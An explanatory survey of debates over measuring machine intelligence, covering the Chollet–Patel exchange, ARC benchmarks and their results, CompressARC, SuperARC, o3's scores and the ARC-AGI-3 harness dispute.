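Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In a separate study, ten online workers attempted each public evaluation task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. The models did better on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones, perhaps because the public tasks had been online since 2019.

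Chollet and colleagues concluded that between 2020 and early 2024, "generality in frontier AI systems had been roughly static", even though the systems had grown enormously. The best score by any method rose only from 20% to 33%. Their claim seems slightly too strong, because going from 0% to 14% is some progress. They also write that no model of this kind scores above 11% without adapting its parameters to the task, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% they report for Claude.

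A low score is also hard to interpret. The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written functions for changing grids, and all that year's entries combined would have reached 49%. Nobody considered those programs more intelligent than a language model in any general sense. Their developers had supplied much of the relevant knowledge.

### Chollet against Patel

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of over a million dollars for solving ARC. On the same day, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on whether larger language models were becoming more intelligent. Patel was partly playing devil's advocate, but he found several weak points in Chollet's argument.

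Chollet argued that a language model is a very large memory that can blend what it has stored. Scaling it up gives it more knowledge and more ready-made solution methods, which makes it more skilful and useful but not more intelligent, because no amount of training can cover everything that might happen in a changing world. He compared this with insects, many of which survive on behaviour that evolution has fixed. If the human environment had been equally predictable, he thought, people wouldn't have needed intelligence.

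Patel's best counterexample was Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after Google gave it a dictionary and a grammar book. The language was not in the model's training data. Patel doubted that he could learn Spanish from a dictionary. Pretraining had apparently made the model better at learning something new, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

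Chollet replied that the model had probably found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. This may be true, but it is difficult to test, because if every success is taken to show that the training data contained a template, no success can count as evidence of learning. Some of his other claims were easier to check. He said that language models could decode a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, when the shift was a common one such as three or five, but failed with a shift of nine, although the method is the same. He also pointed out that a very short program can usually solve an ARC puzzle. If models could write such programs for themselves, he argued, they should solve the puzzles.

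Patel also objected to the word "memorization". He argued that people spend years practising algebra, yet nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has merely memorised it. Chollet partly agreed, saying that much of what people learn in school is memorised and that people always combine memory with reasoning. But he thought people differ from language models because they can also put together a new method when none of the old ones fits.

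Patel and Chollet partly agreed about compression. Patel brought up grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and then, with further training, finds a general rule. Chollet explained this with the minimum description length principle, "that the program that will generalize best is the shortest". He agreed that language models generalise to some degree and said this was because they have to compress what they know into a limited number of parameters. In 2019 he had warned that the shortest program for past situations may leave out what one needs later. The two statements are compatible if compression helps with situations similar to the training data but is not enough for very different ones. Chollet made roughly this distinction when he said that deep learning can only generalise locally. But he gave no measure of how different a situation has to be before compression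 is not enough, and Patel could reasonably ask why a larger network shouldn't find more and more general rules.

Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to tasks that were truly new to it. He thought the field would "quite possibly" be on track for general intelligence if a model solved 80% of ARC without training on data meant to anticipate the test. By May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had reached 53% on the semi-private tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

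Patel asked whether the distinction matters if language models can do most jobs. Chollet answered that memorization can automate almost any work as long as the work doesn't change. So they could have agreed on every economic prediction and still disagreed about whether the models were intelligent.

### Which part is the learner?

Much of the disagreement depends on what we treat as the learning system. Chollet told Patel that a language model in ordinary use is frozen and that "Its state is not adapting to the task at hand." This is true of the parameters. But a model also has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and new text there changes its later predictions. If the system's state includes the context window, that state adapts all the time.

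Suppose first that the learner is the network's architecture together with its training procedure, which is how Chollet's formalism treats game-playing networks. The trained network is then only a skill program, and the pretraining text counts as experience. A procedure that reaches a given skill after a trillion words is a better learner than one that needs ten trillion. Developers who improve a model just by adding text are increasing its skill through more experience, without making the learner more efficient. Chollet agreed with Patel, however, that bigger models learn from fewer examples, at least when the new material resembles what they already know. If so, a bigger network is a somewhat better learner by Chollet's definition.

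In 2026, Hutter, Legg and Genewein treated an architecture and its training algorithm as the learner, as Chollet had, and compared that combination with AIXI. Chollet would divide the learner's performance by the information it used, but they would not.

Suppose instead that the learner is the trained network with its context window. Each ARC puzzle is then a separate task, its demonstrations are the experience, and everything from pretraining becomes part of the priors. In Chollet's formula, generalization difficulty can't be larger than the share of the solution that the network didn't already contain, so GD is at most 1 − P. Since P + E is normally about 1 or more, it follows that, with skill and value set to 1,

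$$\frac{GD}{P + E} \le 1 - P$$

approximately. A network that starts with 30 of the 100 bits in a solution can score at most 0.7. If it has trained on millions of similar puzzles and starts with 95 bits, it can score at most 0.05, even if it gets every answer right. A network that can't solve the task scores 0. A low score can therefore mean that the network learned too little during the test or that it had hardly anything left to learn.

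Chollet makes an exception that helps Patel's side. He says that a tester should correct for knowledge about the world but not for strategies for learning, because those strategies are part of intelligence. If pretraining taught Gemini how grammars work in general, some of that is knowledge about languages and some may be a strategy for learning them. Chollet admits that the boundary is partly subjective. A general strategy contains little information about any particular solution, so it barely increases P and lowers the score only slightly.

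In practice, nobody can measure P for a large language model, so testers look for tasks that its developers are unlikely to have prepared it for. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, produced the correct grid for 84.2% of the public ARC training tasks but 31.0% of those in another set, P-ARC. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain some of this difference, but the P-ARC tasks may also be harder.

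We can also judge a larger system that includes the model. GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private tasks when it answered directly. Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write thousands of Python programs for each task, tested them on the demonstrations, and used the ones that worked best. His system solved 43%. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the rest of the system, including the search and Greenblatt's instructions to the model.

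Jack Cole, an ARC competitor, briefly trained a small language model on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answered. Patel put the model's score at 35%, and Chollet said it would score only 1% or 2% without this training. Chollet considered the method real adaptation, although the model had already been trained on millions of generated puzzles. By the end of 2024, the best entries using similar methods had passed 50%. Chollet and colleagues expected such training to become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pretraining.

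The verdict on scaling under each way of drawing the boundary is roughly as follows:

| Learner | Pretraining counts as | Progress by code length or reward | Progress by Chollet's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training procedure | Experience | Better predictions or more reward over the whole course of learning | The same skill from less information |
| Trained network with its context window | Priors | Better predictions or more reward, whatever the network already knew | Success on tasks that pretraining left largely unsolved |
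| Network with search or extra training on each task | Priors | As above, for the whole system | As above, for the whole system |

Legg and Hutter's measure applies to any of these learners and does not penalize pretraining. But few of its environments consist of predicting human text, so a lower loss on web pages raises a model's score only to the extent that what the model learned helps it act.

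None of these calculations includes the computation used, so the last row may look better than it otherwise would. Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. They argue that a score now means little unless the developer also reports the computing power used.

Chollet still thinks that language models won't scale to general intelligence, according to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post about one of his later talks. He argues that some of their apparent progress comes from people who find particular failures and write corrections for them. If he is right, those improvements are priors supplied by the annotators, and testing what a model can learn on its own requires problems the annotators haven't seen.

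## 2025: compression without pretraining, tried on Chollet's benchmark

Jack Cole's language model trained on each ARC puzzle before answering it, but it had already trained on millions of generated puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tests how far training on the puzzle alone can go. Inspired by the Hutter Prize, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu asked whether lossless compression by itself could produce intelligent behaviour. Their system, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with a new neural network of 76,000 random parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone.

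Other researchers had already applied description length to ARC. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) used two-part codes for the grids, and *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) continued the approach. The total description length includes the model, the details it leaves open, and the cells it gets wrong. The search covers only models written in a hand-designed language for describing grids. Liao and Gu replaced this language with a network that gradient descent can adjust.

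### A puzzle as a file with a missing piece

Suppose a puzzle has three pairs of input and output grids, and the last output is missing. The proposed answer comes from the shortest program that prints the five known grids correctly and may print anything in the sixth place. Whatever it prints there is the answer. If every known output is the input with its red cells turned blue, a program that applies this rule to all three inputs is shorter than one that makes an exception for the last.

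Searching through all programs is impractical, so Liao and Gu fix the program in advance. It runs a neural network on a set of numbers called z, and the network outputs a probability for each colour in each cell of all six grids. A complete code for the puzzle then has three parts:

| Part | What it contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| z | The facts about this puzzle that the network needs | How far the distribution of z is from pure noise |
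| Corrections | The true colours, encoded with the network's probabilities | Sum of −log₂ p over the known cells |
| θ | The network's parameters | Roughly proportional to the sum of their squares |

The corrections use arithmetic coding, as in text compression. For z, Liao and Gu rely on relative entropy coding. The sender and receiver share an endless list of random draws, and the sender gives the position of a draw that suits the puzzle. If one draw in a thousand would do, giving its position takes about 10 bits. Leaving a number in z as standard random noise takes no bits, while fixing it at 2, give or take 0.1, takes about 5.5 bits. Training therefore tends to leave each number as noise unless fixing it shortens the corrections by more bits than it adds.

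Leaving out θ, the loss is

$$L = \text{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) \;-\; \mathbf{E}_z \sum_{g\ \text{known}} \log p_\theta(g \mid z)$$

The first term is the length of z, where μ and Σ are the mean and spread of its distribution, and the second is the length of the corrections. Over 2,000 steps, gradient descent adjusts μ, Σ and θ together to make the sum small. The missing grid doesn't appear in the loss, but the network produces a version of it at every step, and these versions vary because z is random. CompressARC keeps count of them, along with a running average of the outputs, and practically ignores the first 150 steps. It also gives less weight to answers whose colours were uncertain. The two answers with the highest totals become its two permitted guesses.

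The loss is only loosely a code length, because Liao and Gu leave out the bits needed to store θ. At 32 bits each, the 76,000 parameters take up 2.4 million bits, whereas six grids of the maximum size take up about 18,000 bits uncompressed. Relative entropy coding could store the parameters in far fewer bits, but nobody has measured how many. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless" and say it lets the network memorise. In one puzzle, part of z lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000 while the answer stayed the same. They think the network had moved the information into its parameters, where the loss doesn't count it. They also give the corrections more weight than z, which a true code length would not.

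### Symmetries that cost bits to break

If a puzzle's example pairs are reordered, its colours are swapped, or all its grids are flipped or rotated, the network's answers change in the same way. Liao and Gu began with an even more symmetric design, in which any two rows or columns were interchangeable, and then added layers to break the symmetries they didn't want. One layer shifts a grid by one cell in each of eight directions, which provides information about which cells are neighbours. Another carries the highest value found so far along a line, which helps move information across the grid.

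Any remaining asymmetry in a puzzle has to come from z, and encoding z takes bits. With eight colours in play, singling out magenta takes about 3 bits, while a rule that treats all eight alike doesn't need them. The design therefore determines which rules are short. It plays the same role as the reference machine in Kolmogorov complexity, and the choice matters a lot for puzzles this small. Liao and Gu would have preferred something closer to a general computer, such as a neural Turing machine, but gradient descent works poorly on those.

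### A solved puzzle and a failed one

In a puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes", light blue lines divide each input grid into nine boxes. In the outputs, the corner boxes are black and the middle one is magenta. The upper box is red, the lower one blue, the left one yellow and the right one green. CompressARC's answer developed as follows:

| Training steps | Answer grid |
|---|---|
| 50 | The light blue lines are in place, and the other colours are arbitrary |
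| 150 | Neighbouring cells tend to have similar colours |
| 200 | Larger patches of colour end at the lines, and some corners are black |
| 350 | The side boxes have the right colours, but the edges are untidy and the middle is unclear |
| 1,500 | Usually correct, with occasional errors that the counting removes |

Liao and Gu then examined z and found that 14 of its 18 components had fallen to zero information. The other four encoded the rows of the lines, their columns, which colour belongs to which direction, and the special status of magenta and light blue. That is close to how a person would explain the puzzle. Liao and Gu describe this run as lucky. In some repetitions of the experiment, one of the four components also fell to zero, and CompressARC then usually failed to recover the right answer.

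Another puzzle requires continuing a pattern from the edge of the grid to the middle. CompressARC continues it correctly for a short distance and then guesses. A person can repeat the same step until there is no room left, and an ordinary program could do this with a short loop. CompressARC can't repeat an operation many times, so the correct rule has no short description in its network. Better optimisation of the same loss probably wouldn't help much with this puzzle.

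### Scores

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 34.75% of the 400 public training puzzles and 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, which are harder. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card for gaming. Its results at different stages of training were:

| Training steps | Training puzzles, two guesses | Evaluation puzzles, two guesses | Evaluation puzzles, 1,000 guesses |
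|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25% | 1.25% | 3% |
| 500 | 27.5% | 15% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 | 31.75% | 19.25% | 28.75% |
| 1,500 | 33% | 21.5% | 31.75% |
| 2,000 | 34.75% | 20% | 33.75% |

CompressARC produced the right grid at some point for about a third of the evaluation puzzles (last column), but often did not rank it in the top two. Its score of 20% is about the same as the 21% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was pretrained on an enormous amount of text, had scored by answering these puzzles directly.

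Liao and Gu didn't report tests that remove the penalty on z while keeping the symmetries, or the reverse, so it is unclear how much compression contributed. Their only baseline in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* is a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, which they also trained on each puzzle alone. It solved 2.5% of the training puzzles, which shows that not every network does well when trained on a single puzzle. But the U-Net had neither the penalty on z nor CompressARC's specialised layers, so either could explain most of the difference.

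### Few examples, many priors

In Chollet's terms, the learner is the architecture and the training procedure, and its experience is a few grids. The trained network turns z into the whole puzzle, including the test input, which was part of the training. It isn't quite a skill program, because it doesn't turn an input grid into an output grid. CompressARC would have to train again to answer a new test input.

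How much experience CompressARC uses depends on what counts as a round. It seems fairer to treat the grids as presented once and the 2,000 steps as computation, which the formula ignores. If each step counted as a round instead, CompressARC's experience could be very large, because any information it failed to absorb would count again at the next step.

The priors are harder to estimate, but they must be substantial, because CompressARC's design contains a lot of knowledge about ARC even though its parameters start out random. Before training, CompressARC checks whether the known outputs are the same size as their inputs, or as one another, and predicts the size of the answer accordingly. It treats black as the background and leaves out any colour that doesn't appear in the puzzle. Liao and Gu list nine things CompressARC can do, such as cropping, filling gaps and connecting dots with lines.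 They believe each of these abilities comes from particular layers, which they say they designed for that purpose. They acknowledge that their system is heavily engineered, like the older programs that searched through hand-written functions.

However, CompressARC lacks some of the priors that Chollet lists. It can't count, rotate or reflect shapes, or simulate something that pursues a goal. We therefore can't conclude from its failures that compression is a poor way to learn, or from its successes that compression was their main cause. The result does show that a network can start with random parameters, without pretraining, learn a rule from two or three examples, and apply it correctly to a new grid in a fair number of cases.

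CompressARC's results also bear on Chollet's warning that compression can conflict with preparing for an uncertain future. For about a fifth of the evaluation puzzles, a short description of the known grids led to the right answer, so the two did not conflict. The failures on the other four fifths are not evidence for the warning. In the puzzle with the continuing pattern, for instance, the right rule was short, but CompressARC could not express it.

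ARC Prize gave Liao and Gu third place in its 2025 paper awards. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report that Chollet co-wrote, calls such a small network's generalization "remarkable". But CompressARC scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize had said that a large fraction of the tasks in the original benchmark "does not carry much useful signal towards general intelligence", and CompressARC may have solved mainly tasks of this kind.

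ARC Prize calls CompressARC an example of a refinement loop, in which a program improves step by step in response to feedback. By that description, compression is only one possible source of feedback. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers, repeatedly revises its own answer instead. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, about 90 times as many as CompressARC.

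Liao and Gu suggest compressing all the puzzles together with one shared network. What the network learned from one puzzle could then help with others, and it would have less room to memorise any single puzzle. They didn't try this because it would have slowed their experiments. The change would bring the system closer to the Hutter Prize, where one program has to handle the whole file. But the system would no longer start each puzzle from nothing, and whatever the shared network had already learned would count as a prior in Chollet's formula.

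### SuperARC: compression as the test

CompressARC uses compression to solve a test that Chollet designed, whereas *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests compression itself. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* describes SuperARC as defining intelligence in terms of "recursive compression", which means finding a program that generates the data rather than statistical regularities in it. The digits of π, for example, look statistically random, but a short program prints them. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make the narrower claim that such compression is necessary for comprehension, and they accept that a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack common sense.

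In some of their experiments, models that specialise in time series predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple structure, the best of the three models was right 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, which is what guessing achieves. In the main test, language models received 100 short binary sequences and had to give a formula that reproduces each one. A correct answer can take several forms. For 0101010101, a model could copy out the digits, list the positions of the 1s (2, 4, 6, 8, 10), or write "repeat 01 five times". The score is

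$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

where ρ₃ is the share of sequences that the model copied, ρ₂ the share for which it listed positions, and ρ₁ the share that it reproduced correctly in some other way. Each δ measures how well the formulas of that type compressed the sequences. It is about 0.76 if the formula is as complex as the sequence and approaches 1 as the formula gets simpler.

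To estimate complexity, the researchers ran a very large number of small programs and recorded how often they produced each short string. Strings produced often count as simple. The researchers split longer strings into blocks, add up the complexity estimates for the distinct blocks, and add log₂ of the number of times each block occurs. If a 10-bit block occurs eight times, the total is 10 + log₂ 8 = 13 bits instead of 80. They acknowledge that the result depends on block size and can miss patterns that span blocks.

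| System | Copied | Listed positions | Correct in another way | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0% | 14% | 6% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also got every sequence wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have often become worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests made for people. Resampling the 100 sequences hardly changed the scores, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual items.

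But there are good reasons to doubt that the scores measure compression. GPT-4.5's answers have a δ of 0.42, well below the 0.76 of Gemini's plain copies. By the researchers' own measure, GPT-4.5 made the sequences more complex, yet it scored five times as high as Gemini because the scoring weights listing positions ten times as heavily as copying. Copying can also be the right answer, because some of the study's binary sequences were random. A model that recognises a random sequence and prints it has compressed it about as well as possible but gets almost no credit.

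The perfect score in the first row is also not an independent result. The researchers use the same method to measure complexity and to set the standard for the best answer, and they say it would achieve a perfect score. Their table also lists AIXI, which is incomputable. The zeros are puzzling too, because a model that only repeated each sequence would score 0.008. Repeating a short string is easy for a language model, so the newer models probably wrote incorrect formulas instead. The researchers deliberately kept their prompts as simple as possible. Prompting the models for the shortest correct program, and allowing copying where nothing shorter exists, would show how much of the result comes from the wording.

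The models did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary integers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas and recommend using only binary sequences, which are less likely to have been in the training data. Their definition of intelligence comes from Solomonoff's tradition, which doesn't count prior knowledge against a system, but they exclude familiar sequences for much the same reason that Chollet wrote new puzzles. Unlike Chollet, they don't expect people to do well on their test.

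## 2024 to 2026: ARC-AGI results and the dispute over what they show

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that a score of 80% on ARC, without training aimed at the test, would be a promising sign. Six months later, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5% of the semi-private tasks. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

### o3 on the original puzzles

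Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives results for two settings. In one, o3 worked through each task 6 times, and in the other, 1,024 times.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private tasks solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation tasks solved | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

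The costs are estimates, which ARC Prize later recalculated using the price of another model, o3-pro. On launch day, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) cited a lower figure of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles with 6 samples, or about $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which he had said earlier language models could not do. But he didn't think it was generally intelligent. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, although people find them straightforward. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC Prize's next benchmark, while a smart person would still score over 95%. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but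 hard for AI.

It is debatable whether o3 met the condition he had given Patel. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody can tell how much it raised the score. People solve the puzzles without first practising on 300 others, though one can argue that the training tasks exist to be trained on and that each semi-private task follows a different rule. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 53%, well short of 80%.

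Chollet speculated that o3 scored higher than earlier language models because it could combine small stored programs into new ones, while earlier models could only fetch and apply the programs they had stored. He thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought, with another model judging which were promising. If so, more training of the 2019 to 2023 kind would never have produced the result. He still considered it a weakness that o3 couldn't check its programs by running them, because they were written in ordinary language, and that it depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts.

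### Pfister and Jud's objection

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argue that o3's score was due to knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence. Both worked at Lab42, the institute that had hosted two earlier ARC competitions.

They argue that the structure of ARC's puzzles makes trial and error possible. Every rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as moving, mirroring and recolouring, so a solver can try out combinations and check each one on the demonstrations before submitting an answer. Most problems outside the benchmark don't allow this kind of trial and error. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who makes a mistake may not get a second attempt. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but only if its designers already know how the relevant part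 of the world behaves. Real problems also often require the solver to find a useful way to describe them, while ARC supplies the description.

This is a convincing criticism of the benchmark, but it fits o3 less well than it fits the older programs that searched through hand-written functions. According to ARC Prize's token counts, each sample contained about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words). o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, and 170 times as much computation added only 12 points. Greenblatt's system had needed thousands of programs per task to reach 43%. o3's search was directed very effectively, presumably by what the network had learned in training. So the part of the objection about knowledge holds up better than the part about brute force. Pfister and Jud also make the point about knowledge, noting that ARC limited the computation competitors could use during the test but not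 the training they did beforehand.

Their definition draws on both traditions. It counts an agent as more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. The diversity resembles Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments, and the preference for less knowledge resembles Chollet's accounting for priors. But they reject Chollet's restriction to a human scope, because an AI might be useful in domains where human assumptions fail, such as the world of bacteria. Their ideal test would place each system in worlds it has never seen. For instance, it might have to use an alien body to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. The worlds would share nothing except some regularity, and no system would enter the same one twice.

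They had not built this test, and they leave open how to measure efficiency or diversity and how to trade one off against the other. These choices caused trouble for both formulas. The language a designer uses to generate random worlds favours some worlds over others, as the reference machine does in Υ.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released its second benchmark in March 2025. The new tasks kept the coloured grids but had harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. To make sure people could solve every task, ARC Prize had more than 400 untrained people try them. They needed about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the original tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

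The released o3 scored 3.0% on the benchmark in May 2025, lower than Chollet had predicted for the preview version. An Nvidia team won that year's competition with 24%, using a 4-billion-parameter model that trained on generated puzzles and then on each test puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% in ARC Prize's results.

ARC Prize attributes part of this progress to training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles, which may cover the possible rules so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a chain of thought from Google's Gemini 3 Deep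 Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's usual colour scheme.

The model had therefore clearly seen ARC data, but we can't infer how much this raised its score, because knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives a better indication of what practice can achieve. It describes a network of 75 million parameters trained from scratch only on ARC data. After about four hours on a single processor, including training, the network had solved about 76% of the original public evaluation tasks, almost exactly what o3 had scored on the semi-private tasks with 6 samples. The same approach solved only 17% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2. Practice and a specialised design can therefore produce a high score on the original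 benchmark, but at this scale they don't come close to explaining a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

Compression-based methods have also made some progress on ARC-AGI-2 without large models. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system without neural networks that searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. CompressARC solved about 4%. As with CompressARC, much of AlexNot's knowledge is built into its design, since hand-written pattern-matchers for objects and similar concepts guide its search.

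### Games without instructions

The third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games, so fast reactions don't help. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell, though not every game allows all of these. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by acting what the keys do, what the objects are and how to win. The earlier benchmarks did not require this.

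Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As with the original puzzles, the designers assumed only Core Knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions like green for "go". Random play must succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, except in tutorial levels.

ARC Prize also wanted every game to be new, and in practice it tests novelty by compression. The designers compare two programs that each solve one game with a single program that solves both. If the single program is at least 50% shorter than the other two combined, the games are probably too similar. Taken literally, this threshold is lenient. If two 1,000-line solutions shared 900 lines, a joint program would need 1,100 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 2,000, so the games would pass.

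There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for the competition. The public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026). The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, because ARC Prize had concluded that its earlier hidden tasks were too similar to the published tasks.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, although an average person does not solve all of them.

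### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent gets (h/a)² for that level, so taking twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit. Levels that it doesn't complete earn nothing. Later levels weigh more, and a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, is scored as

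$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,(h_l/a_l)^2}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game and gets stuck on the last:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Credit | Weight | Credit × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
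| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.22, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 28%. If the agent had played the first four levels as efficiently as people, it would have scored 67%. An agent that beats the baseline can earn a little extra on a level, but a cap stops this from making up for levels it fails. The benchmark score is the average over all games. To save money, ARC Prize ends an attempt at a level after five times the human number of actions, when completing it would earn only 4% for that level.

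Because the metric squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent that completes every level but always takes three times as many actions as people scores 11% rather than 33%. The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48%.

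### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

The main results of 2026 on the semi-private games were as follows:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6's score comes from ARC Prize's corrected April paper. In a five-level game, matching people on only the tutorial level earns 6.7%, so a score of 0.50% is equivalent to doing that in about one game in thirteen. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still presented the two Astra scores as the results that needed explaining.

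In July, after Sol had scored 7.8%, OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model can see and remember. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and any brief notes it had written in its replies, but it had to work out its plan again. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, and some levels take people 50 moves.

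OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep Sol's private reasoning from move to move and the other to summarise older material instead of dropping it. On the public games, Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. The model was the same, so forgetting had caused much of its apparent inability to learn.

ARC Prize had reason to be wary of harnesses, because they can contain their designers' knowledge of the games. In one experiment, a harness that researchers had built with a few public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize wants to measure what the model itself can do, and argues that a future general intelligence won't need help tailored to each new task.

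The changes OpenAI asked for are different because they contain nothing about the games. In September, ARC Prize adopted both approaches. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's memory features, which for Astra are summaries of long histories and hidden reasoning that persists between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run with the adapter scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, while the run with the Standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,000.

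On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Much of the press coverage instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that TNW made it too. Rival developers can't use the adapter that Astra used, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* complains, but ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result on its leaderboard.

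The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. The 62.7% result is still informative, since the Standard harness also tests whether a model can tell what is worth writing down.

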